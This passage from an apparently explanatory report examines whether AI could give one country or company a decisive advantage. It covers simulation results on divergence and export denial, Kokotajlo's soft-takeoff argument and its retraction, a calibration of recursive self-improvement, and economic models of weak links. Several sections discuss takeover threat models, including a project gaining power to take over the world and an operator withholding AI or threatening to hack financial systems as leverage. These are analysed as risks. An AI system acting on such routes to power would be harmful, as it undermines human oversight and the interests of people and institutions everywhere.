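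Some of the head starts are also very generous. The average draw widens the technology and deployment gaps by 0.5 each per year, so both gaps reach 1.0 after 24 months if we ignore copying and feedback. With fast capital, the leader is then already seven times as rich per person as the follower, before its lead has had to sustain itself.

Finally, λx stays the same over the 20 years. Because the gaps are logarithms, the ratio is squared each time a gap doubles, so a leader that is twice as rich becomes 4, then 16, then 256 times as rich. In reality, followers may copy more when they are further behind, because they have more to gain, and research may get harder. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would level off at some very large size.

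Sytsma did check several other choices. Using a fiftyfold threshold instead of a hundredfold one raises the share by about one percentage point, and cutting capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 changes the share of runs that diverge by less than one point. Neither check varies the range for λx. He says the model is not a forecast and doesn't show that a decisive advantage is inevitable.

Governments could do harm by treating such numbers as odds. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that an all-out race is itself a serious danger to American security. They describe a race driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will keep an overwhelming lead. The economist Jason Furman doubts this belief and expects being first to matter only in some areas, according to an interview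 reported in *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026).

### Whether the follower can stop it

Sytsma also tests what happens if the follower responds. He takes the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and goes back to the moment when the leader first became five times as rich. From then on the follower applies one of two policies.

Full-stack denial means cutting the leader off from advanced chips and making it harder for the leader to build data centres. Ecosystem containment means keeping the leader's AI out of other markets, for example through technical standards and rules on what governments may buy. Sytsma tries each policy at three strengths. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevents within the 20 years.

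| Policy | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Containment does little with or without self-improving AI. Strong denial nearly always works without self-improving AI but usually fails with it, although the 92.8 per cent figure comes from only about 80 runs. When strong denial fails against self-improving AI, it delays the hundredfold gap by little more than a year on average.

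The main reason for the difference is that denial mostly affects hardware and learning from use, while a self-improving leader gets ahead through research. But the result also depends on Sytsma's assumption about how much denial can slow research. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so a leader with a λx of 0.30 still has 0.24 after the policy starts, and its lead keeps growing. If chip controls could slow AI research by more than that, denial would work better than it does in the table.

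When AI improves itself, strong denial that starts while the gap is still small prevents about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps, but that share falls quickly as the follower waits. Sytsma concludes that the timing of denial matters more than its strength. The evidence for this is weaker when AI doesn't improve itself, because strong denial then works about equally well across a range of early starting points.

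To use export restrictions against the leader, a follower must also control something that the leader needs and can't soon replace, such as ASML's chip-printing machines. Today the United States restricts exports of advanced chips, but it is the leader in AI, not a follower.

### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly in every task. Once AI does most of the work, doubling the amount of AI nearly doubles the effective supply of labour, and there is never a shortage of people to do the rest.

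In an appendix he relaxes this assumption. Suppose AI supplies A times as much labour as people do. A 1 per cent increase in AI then raises the total effective supply of labour by s per cent, where

s = A^ε / (1 + A^ε).

The number ε measures how easily AI can replace people, with 1 meaning perfect replacement. If ε is 0.5 and AI and people supply equal amounts of labour, adding more AI helps half as much as it would if AI did all the work (s = 0.5). If AI supplies a hundred times as much labour as people do, adding more helps 91% as much (s = 0.91). Sytsma concludes that imperfect replacement changes how fast a lead grows but doesn't necessarily stop it from becoming decisive.

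That conclusion holds for the values of ε he considers, which lie between 0 and 1. If production can't do without some human tasks (the weak links mentioned earlier), ε is negative. With ε = −1 and a hundred times as much AI labour as human labour, s is only about 0.01, so adding more AI achieves almost nothing until machines can do the remaining tasks too. The appendix uses algebra and doesn't repeat the 4,000 runs, so it doesn't show how many of the hundredfold gaps would remain under even a mild version of this constraint.

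*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates competition between the United States and China, and its results are much more hopeful for the follower. The United States stays ahead in output while AI mainly helps people with their work. Once AI can produce things independently, growth depends more on how many AI agents a country has and how capable they are. China may then narrow the gap, and under some conditions overtake. AI that replaces workers makes a hundredfold lead possible in Sytsma's model, but in this one it can help the follower catch up, because the follower can add agents quickly.

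Sytsma models whole economies and assumes that markets within each one are competitive. The model therefore bears on whether one country could control the world economy, but not on whether one company could. It also leaves out third countries and trade in goods and services. A real follower might buy the leader's AI or join with other countries against the leader.

### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual progress

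Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued earlier that a single AI project could dominate without any sudden jump. He accepted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At the speed Christiano predicted, a lead of three years or even four months might give as large an advantage as 30 years did then.

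Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. The leading project wouldn't need to discover more than everyone else combined, because it could use all the published research while keeping its own discoveries secret. It could live on investors' money instead of selling products that rivals could copy. Kokotajlo expected leaks to speed up much less than research. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would become able to take over the world at 30 per cent or more.

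One objection is that the followers could pool their research and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo replied that research is harder to pool than trade, because AI progress depends on a few very able people who talk face to face. A coalition that succeeded might also come to dominate.

A few months later, he wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his original argument was wrong because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks and the rival gains 10 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If the rival speeds up to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months, and the leader would need 300 to stay three years ahead. It could build that lead if it made nearly all its discoveries itself. But if 90 per cent of its new ideas come from public research, faster public research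 helps both projects equally and the lead in time shrinks.

The correction also matters for the growth arguments of Davidson and of MacAskill and Moorhouse, which derive a growing lead in output from a constant lead in time. A leader that learns mostly from the same sources as everyone else will struggle to keep its lead in time constant. Sytsma cites the 2019 post as an argument that gradual progress can lead to dominance, without mentioning that Kokotajlo had withdrawn it. The hardware moat avoids this mistake because it works through income and data centres and doesn't require secret ideas.

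How fast ideas spread is very uncertain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower to find out how long a pause in AI development could last. He assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. To fit those numbers, the follower must get 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas, and copying them must close about a tenth of the gap each month. Copying alone would then halve the gap in six and a half months. With Sytsma's most favourable value for the follower, a λx of −0.30, halving it would take more than two years. The models measure technology differently, and neither rate is estimated from data. But if ideas spread nearly as fast as Gan assumes, Sytsma's range of λx values makes it too hard for followers to catch up.

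Kokotajlo still thinks that a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster. He also thinks a single company could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. A company could reach that share much more easily if its AI could do most of the research.

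## Whether AI research could speed itself up enough to cause a jump

In Sytsma's simulations, nearly every hundredfold gap depended on the assumption that AI improves itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong self-improvement would have to be for progress to take off, and roughly estimates its current strength.

They look for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up without any growth in human researchers, compute or other outside inputs. This condition matters because leading AI companies have been doubling or tripling their staff every year and buying far more chips, which could speed up progress for a while with no help from AI. Automating research isn't enough, because an AI system might do everything human researchers do and still make slower progress each year if the difficulty of making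 discoveries grew faster than the system's ability to make them. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion overlooked this possibility.

### The feedback loop

Better algorithms, meaning better methods of building and training AI, give a company a more capable system from the same chips. That system adds to the company's research effort by writing code and running experiments. This research produces even better algorithms, and the loop repeats.

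Cunningham and colleagues measure algorithms by their efficiency, which doubles when a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. By one simple measure, the compute needed to train a model to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

Whether progress speeds up depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which the yearly gain in efficiency rises when efficiency itself rises by 1 per cent. Suppose efficiency stands at 100 and the company adds 50 in a year, so growth is 50 per cent. Later, with the same staff and chips, efficiency has reached 200. If the elasticity is 1, the yearly gain has doubled to 100 and growth is still 50 per cent. If it is 1.2, the gain is about 115 and growth has risen to 57 per cent. If it is 0.8, the gain is about 87 and growth has fallen to 44 per cent. Each further doubling of efficiency changes the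 growth rate by the same proportion, so growth keeps speeding up if the elasticity stays above 1 and keeps slowing if it stays below 1.

This elasticity combines two effects. Existing algorithms directly make new ones easier or harder to find, and they also produce better AI that helps with the search. The condition for acceleration is

d + (e × r × c) > 1,

where

- d is the percentage change in the yearly gain when algorithms are 1 per cent better and research effort stays the same;
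- e is the percentage change in the yearly gain when research effort rises by 1 per cent;
- r is how much research effort rises when AI ability rises;
- c is how much AI ability rises when algorithms improve.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that d is well below one. Without help from AI, research there has needed ever more people to keep up the same rate of progress. If d is also below one for AI, we can subtract it from both sides and divide by 1 − d:

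[e / (1 − d)] × r × c > 1.

The part in square brackets, called the return to research, is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve for each extra 1 per cent of research effort. If progress has been steady, researchers can estimate the return without measuring d and e separately, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

### Putting numbers into the condition

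Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and the compute available for experiments have all roughly tripled each year.

They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to put models on a common scale. They assume that a better algorithm helps as much as an equal percentage increase in training compute. The past relationship between compute and index scores then gives a c of about 6.5. Making algorithms 1 per cent better adds about 0.065 points, and making them three times as good adds about seven.

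Progress therefore accelerates only if r is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point must make research more than about 15 per cent more productive. At that threshold, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points, which adds 1 per cent to research effort, which improves algorithms by another 1 per cent, so the loop sustains itself without accelerating.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive than Opus 4.7 did. To see whether models have been achieving this, Cunningham and colleagues go back to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points less than Opus 4.8. At that time it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all, and one influential experiment found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic engineers surveyed about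 a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported that AI made them about four times as productive.

A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, since 1.09^16 is about 4. To reach 15 per cent a point, the total gain would have to be more than ninefold.

Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their speed-up. Making engineers four times as fast also doesn't make a company's research four times as fast, because experiments still need chips. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would come to 2 to 4 per cent per point. The comparison also combines one model's speed-up with another's index score.

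### Why the answer could change

An average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. Suppose, for example, that productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last four points would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. These figures are hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues do think r is rising. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

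Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its human researchers. Models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, though more code need not mean more discoveries. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less.

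That share matters because r can also be estimated from spending. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from a 2023 study that one extra index point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the same AI. If a company spends half of its research budget on running AI researchers, r is half of those figures, or between 0.075 and 0.15. Even on the higher figure, AI would have to take up about half of the budget before progress accelerated. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what companies spend this way.

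The threshold is uncertain too. A more recent estimate is that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort has still been tripling each year, the return to research is about 2 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But research effort may now be growing faster as well, because of AI coding. If it were growing fivefold a year while algorithms improved threefold, the threshold would be about 23 per cent. The calibration therefore gives only a weak reason to doubt that acceleration had begun by mid-2026.

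Better measurements might not settle this question soon. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmark scores may not reflect how much research AI automates. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that experts at a workshop on automated AI research disagreed about whether such research would accelerate or level off, and that new data may not resolve their disagreement.

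### Chips, data and judgement

Companies test new algorithms by training models with them, which takes a lot of compute. In 2024 about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs, and nearly all the rest went into experiments. A million AIs doing research would be of limited use if they all had to wait for the same chips. But better researchers might choose better experiments, or learn as much from smaller ones.

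*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace compute. If labour is a good substitute, a fixed stock of chips slows the loop only a little, but if it is a poor one, r falls towards zero as AI labour becomes plentiful. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of an economic model to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, which gave conflicting results.

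Also, some algorithms help only when a company trains larger models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which ability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If both are 10, ability is 100, and improving the algorithms tenfold changes nothing until the company gets more compute. Past algorithms may have this property because companies expected to have more chips every year and looked for methods that would suit the larger supply. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work well on a fixed amount of compute.

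Data could also slow the loop. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as filtering out bad training text. A company can gain from such filtering only once. But it can keep producing new training exercises, and AI could help design them.

Human judgement is harder to assess. Mythos Preview's score of 64 per cent suggests that models already make some research decisions well. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for a well-defined optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. If AI can do every part of research except choosing which big questions to pursue, the speed of research will depend on how quickly people make those choices.

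The supply of chips depends on politics as well as money. At least 20 American data-centre projects fell through in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, and developers have cancelled $85 billion worth in three years. That is much less than the roughly $205 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend on infrastructure in 2026 alone, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). By definition, self-sustaining acceleration doesn't need additional chips, so cancelled data centres would stop it only if AI research couldn't keep speeding itself up with the chips it already had.

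The loop itself could also fund more chips. Better AI brings in more revenue or investment, which the company spends on compute. Cunningham and colleagues leave this effect out of their calibration because it would work more slowly. Including it would make acceleration easier to reach.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that companies could overcome these limits without extra chips if AI did all the research on AI software. Suppose algorithms that are 1 per cent more efficient let a company get 1 per cent more work from its AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if the return to research is more than one. Eth and Davidson judge that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, based on past data on how much research effort improves algorithms. Even if they are right, the loop may be too weak today, because people still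 do much of the research.

They also consider whether the months it takes to train a new system and the cost of experiments would slow progress. They reply that better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient in the past, so each round of progress could shorten the next. This argument is stronger for experiments that can shrink as algorithms improve than for questions that researchers can answer only by training a very large model.

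Even a strong feedback loop would eventually reach a limit. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, expect the size of the explosion to depend on how much automation speeds up research at first, the returns to further research, and how far today's software is from the physical limits of efficiency. Progress could accelerate for a few months and then stall because little was left to improve. This would still be a capability jump if those months contained several years' worth of progress at the old rate.

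### Accelerating research but not the economy

The loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this ability narrow capability, and they call the abilities that raise economic output broad capability. Narrow capability could accelerate while broad capability keeps improving at about the same rate.

Computers can easily check some kinds of work, including parts of AI research. A new training method either reaches the target score with less compute or it doesn't, so an AI system can quickly try thousands of variations and keep the best. Nobody can test thousands of ways of running a hospital that quickly. If algorithms start to improve twice as fast, but each improvement helps half as much with work such as running hospitals, AI gets better at that work no faster than before.

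In that case, a jump in capability would not by itself lead to fast automation of the economy. A company might have by far the best AI for writing software and proving theorems but no system that could replace most of the workforce. That might change quickly, however, if the narrow system's research produced a way for AI to learn from very few examples or to keep learning while in use.

Even AI research might speed up only in spurts, because AI helps with some parts more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI improves one of them until it needs almost no compute. Total compute falls by about half, so efficiency roughly doubles, but then progress stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If software already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, that figure can at most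 double.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, saw gains run out in this way when it asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the easy improvements cheaply, but their progress more or less stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost more at first, about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, but their returns fell much more slowly.

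The comparison dates from July 2026, and newer models may do better. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 performed strongly on a budget version of the NanoGPT task and was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. In September, METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but it had not yet finished a fuller assessment of Anthropic based on much more internal information.

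A few successful rounds of self-improvement would not show whether AI research could speed itself up enough to cause a jump. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, cautions that gains over several generations of AI do not imply sustained acceleration. For that, each generation would also have to make later improvements easier to find.

### What the companies report

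The calibration stops at Opus 4.8, and for newer models the companies have published only broader judgements. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the model well below the company's human researchers and engineers. It also states that the model's effect on the speed of internal AI research is in line with current trends. Those trends were already rising, so this doesn't rule out a feedback loop that is slowly strengthening.

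Anyone who repeats the calibration with newer models will also have to recalculate the 15 per cent threshold. Epoch AI moved its index to a new statistical method on 4 November 2026, according to *Our latest work*, so a point may no longer represent the same amount of progress.

Google DeepMind has given two accounts that seem to conflict. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but that the research has not sped up significantly from end to end. On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Gemini, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks to 18 November.

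The News International describes what he meant by recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. This makes the two accounts easier to reconcile, because AI can help a great deal with that work without accelerating overall progress, especially while people limit the pace. In September, AI did about three quarters of the work or more in 91 per cent of the lab's code changes, up from 44 per cent in April, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

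Kavukcuoglu has also sounded more cautious. In *Deepmind*, a German summary of a company podcast, Schock (2026) reports him as saying that AI agents now plan and evaluate some of the experiments for the next Gemini model, but that the lab is still some way from recursive self-improvement. The summary is second-hand, so its exact wording deserves little weight. The loop may also have strengthened between the October report and the November interview. Faster releases alone can't show this, because Google was spending heavily on new data centres at the same time.

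### What acceleration could do to the balance of power

Cunningham and colleagues think that if AI research speeds itself up, small differences in technical skill between AI companies could become large differences in ability and power. They ask readers to imagine Anthropic or the US government having AI vastly superior to anyone else's.

Their threshold suggests one way this could happen. Suppose two companies start out improving their algorithms at the same rate, but the combined elasticity is 1.05 at the first and 0.95 at the second. Once each has doubled its efficiency ten times, the first company's algorithms are improving twice as fast as the second's. Ten doublings is a thousandfold improvement, so a small difference in elasticity would matter only after a lot of progress. The second company could use that time to copy the first. Cunningham and colleagues don't model rivals or copying,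 so they show how one developer's progress might accelerate but not how long its lead would last.

No company had pulled far ahead on Epoch AI's index by October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place, and that Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the top than any Gemini model had been since February.

Governments and courts might adapt too slowly to a sudden acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues warn that political elites could briefly gain power and use it to capture institutions, and could then stay in control after the technical lead had gone. They also expect AI's abilities to accelerate in narrow areas before they accelerate broadly. Whoever leads in AI might then advance rapidly in software, mathematics and computational chemistry while still depending on other people and companies for most physical and less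 predictable work.

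## Economic models in which unautomated tasks slow the change

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that if AI could do some kinds of work but not others, it would add surprisingly little to output for several decades. The essential tasks it couldn't do, known as "weak links", would still limit production.

Economists also call this the O-ring theory, after the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 because its rubber O-ring seals turned brittle in the cold, a failure that perfecting every other part would not have prevented.

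### What unlimited software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti treat production as a long list of tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever costs less. Suppose a machine costs $30 an hour and finishes ten units of a task in that time, while a worker costs $20 an hour and finishes five. The machine costs $3 a unit and the worker $4, so the firm uses the machine. If the machine finished only seven units an hour, each would cost about $4.30, and the firm would keep the worker.

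A machine can fully replace a person within a task, but one task is a poor substitute for another. For example, a builder with unlimited drawings still needs bricks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is the percentage by which firms change the ratio in which they use two tasks when the tasks' relative price changes by 1 per cent. If σ is less than 1, total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks.

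To find out what unlimited amounts of some tasks would be worth, we can divide all tasks into two groups. Total output Y depends on the amounts Y₁ and Y₂ of each:

Y^(−k) = a₁Y₁^(−k) + a₂Y₂^(−k), where k = (1 − σ)/σ.

The a's are fixed weights. In a competitive market, each term's share of the total on the right equals the share of spending that goes to that group. Suppose the second group accounts for a share s of spending, and machines then make Y₂ unlimited. Because its exponent is negative, the second term falls to zero, leaving 1 − s of the original total. Solving for Y, output is multiplied by

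(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

If σ is 0.5, this equals 1/(1 − s), the same as for a job whose steps must be done in sequence. If the steps that take 90 per cent of the time become instant, the job takes a tenth as long, and the same people can finish ten times as many jobs.

| Share of spending on the unlimited tasks | Output if σ = 0.2 | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times |
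| 50% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 7.2 times | 100 times |

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so in this table unlimited software would raise output by at most 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. At their preferred σ of 0.3, output would rise by just under a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a newer calculation by Jones in which AI replaces half of all inputs and output rises by 19 per cent, which fits a σ of 0.2.

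Most of the gain in output comes from automating the last tasks. With σ at 0.5, automating the first half of the tasks doubles output, going from 50 to 90 per cent multiplies it by five, and going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies it by ten. If machines took over the last tasks in quick succession, the economy could therefore change slowly for decades and then very fast. A lead in automation would also bring a larger advantage near the end. If two countries start out equally rich and one automates 90 per cent of its tasks while the other automates 80, the first becomes twice as rich as the second. If they reach 99 and 90 per cent, it becomes ten times as rich.

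The formula understates the gain in one respect because it treats displaced workers as idle. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work is half of all labour. If everyone who did it moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the existing workers, the labour on those tasks would double. With the supply of machines unchanged, output would rise by about 48 per cent instead of 19. Few accountants could quickly become as good as existing electricians, but over 20 years many people would train for different jobs.

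The projected rise in output depends heavily on σ. *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes an estimate in which the remote workforce grows a thousandfold and about a third of tasks can be done remotely. Output would rise 300-fold with a σ of 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold with a σ of 0.5. The higher value is based on how quickly work moved online during the pandemic. That is weak evidence that one task can replace another, because people who moved online, such as lawyers meeting clients by video, kept doing the same tasks.

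Jones and Tonetti base their value for σ on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. One review of many such studies puts the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.3, and other recent estimates lie between 0.4 and 0.7. This elasticity should be higher than σ because it includes the effect of firms handing whole tasks to machines. But all of these estimates are based on past technology.

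The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on growth came from the economist Daron Acemoglu in 2024, when AI was much weaker than it is now. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that he combined evidence on which tasks generative AI could affect with estimates of how much money it would save. If AI cut the cost of tasks worth 5 per cent of the economy by 15 per cent, for example, productivity would rise by 0.75 per cent. According to Jones and Tonetti, Acemoglu's own figures implied that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. After ten years, AI would have made the economy less than 1 per cent larger on Acemoglu's estimate and about 7 per cent larger on theirs. Even the higher figure would be far too small to give anyone control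 of the economy, but neither estimate is much help in predicting the effects of AI that could do nearly all work.

### What automation has contributed since 1950

Output per unit of labour and capital, which economists call total factor productivity, grew by 1.2 per cent a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate how much of this growth came from automation.

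If machines improve gradually, a firm replaces a worker when the machine becomes equally cheap, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have improved much. Jones and Tonetti doubt, for example, that a graduate today, without a computer, would write a much better essay than a graduate of 1950. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

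If a capability jump instead cut a machine's cost overnight from $5 to $1 a unit, while a worker cost $4, the first firms to switch would save $3 a unit immediately. The gain could be large if this happened in many tasks at once.

Jones and Tonetti then imagine that machines had kept improving since 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. At least 87 per cent of productivity growth would have disappeared. Machines would have kept getting better at the same third of the work, but the tasks people still did would have limited growth.

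The 87 per cent is much less certain than it looks. No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated in different years. According to its answers, machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half of that, the estimated advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The estimate of lost growth also depends on σ. It is 57 per cent if σ is 0.1 and more than 100 per cent if σ is 0.5. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at around half.

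### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to model the future. Part of each year's output pays for research, which improves the machines. Better machines take over more tasks, and output rises further. Jones and Tonetti run two versions of this loop.

In the first, AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years. Growth in income per person starts at 2 per cent a year and reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In 2060, people are 13 per cent richer than they would have been with steady growth. The growth rates in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a talk given in May, are about a tenth of a percentage point higher than those in Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 draft. In February, Jones put the 2060 income gain at 19 per cent.

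The second version assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Like Davidson's curves, the equations stop being realistic well before then. The blogger Bayesian Investor cites a later version in which growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040. Income would then double in less than six years, which is faster than any large country has sustained but much slower than the yearly doublings in Binder's automated economy. The simulation starts with growth above 4 per cent, about twice the actual long-run rate, so its dates are probably too early even on its own assumptions.

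Long-run growth depends on the last few tasks. Growth explodes if machines eventually do everything, but if people always have to do 3 per cent of the tasks, it eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In the slower version, these two futures look the same for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from decades of ordinary growth which one was coming.

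The distant future is also very sensitive to the strength of the feedback loop, which is approximately

(yearly improvement in people + x/(1 − σ)) / current growth of total output,

where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth eventually explodes if the result is more than 1. With the computer industry's x of about 4, it is (0.5 + 5.7)/3, or about 2. The slower version comes out at 0.95, just below the threshold, which implies that growth eventually settles at 19 per cent a year. At 0.90 growth would settle at 9 per cent, and at 1.05 it would explode. No estimate of past automation is accurate enough to tell these apart. The forecast of slow growth until 2075 is more robust, provided machines don't start taking over tasks much faster than before.

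### Who earns the income, and who can cut off supply

When tasks are poor substitutes, income goes to whatever is scarce. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, the supply of computing rises tenfold relative to total output, and computers take over no new tasks, then computing's share of income falls to a tenth of what it was.

Computers' share of income in American private business rose from 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3 per cent. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the price of computing has fallen so far that the share still shrank. An operator that supplied unlimited software might likewise end up with only a few per cent of income, while electricians, landowners and the makers of scarce machines earned much more. Jones gives ASML's chip-printing machines as an example of a weak link.

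Workers who do the remaining tasks can benefit too. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the fact that radiologists do much more than read scans. He expects wages to fall in jobs that AI can do entirely, which may include driving for Uber.

AI's share could, however, exceed the historical share of computers, because AI may keep taking over new tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, capital's share of income goes to 100 per cent if machines eventually do everything and to zero if some tasks always need people. In between, it stays near 37 per cent. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) find in *Data-Driven Automation* that automation driven by data could bring explosive growth while wages stagnate in the long run, even though the last human tasks disappear slowly.

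Jones and Tonetti also assume competition. A single operator could deliberately keep AI scarce. With σ at 0.5, raising the price of a task by 10 per cent reduces its use by only about 5 per cent, so the operator earns more by selling less at a higher price. The cost of going back to human workers limits how high the price can go, but that cost would rise as people lost the training for the work.

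An operator might gain the power to do damage before it gains the income. Jones warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can do great harm. A system that was superhuman only at software might add a few per cent to output, yet a criminal could use it to hack the financial system. An operator could threaten to do the same, or withhold the system in the way Carvalho describes. It could therefore gain economic control, in the sense of denying others something they need, before machines can do the last tasks.

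### If machines can do all the essential work

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) starts where Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation ends. He assumes that AGI can do any job, including physical work, given enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. Compute here includes the energy and machinery that physical work needs.

He divides work into bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, delivering goods and maintaining infrastructure, while supplementary work might include live performance, hospitality and academic economics. In his model, AI eventually does every type of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. If some essential tasks were left to people alone, the amount of those tasks would stay fixed while others kept growing, and it would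 become profitable to move compute to the scarce ones. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

When all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work, and A converts compute into output. People and compute now simply add up, so a shortage of people no longer holds anything back. If Q and H are both 100, workers earn half of all income. If Q then grows to 9,900, output is 50 times as large, wages are the same as before, and workers earn 1 per cent of income.

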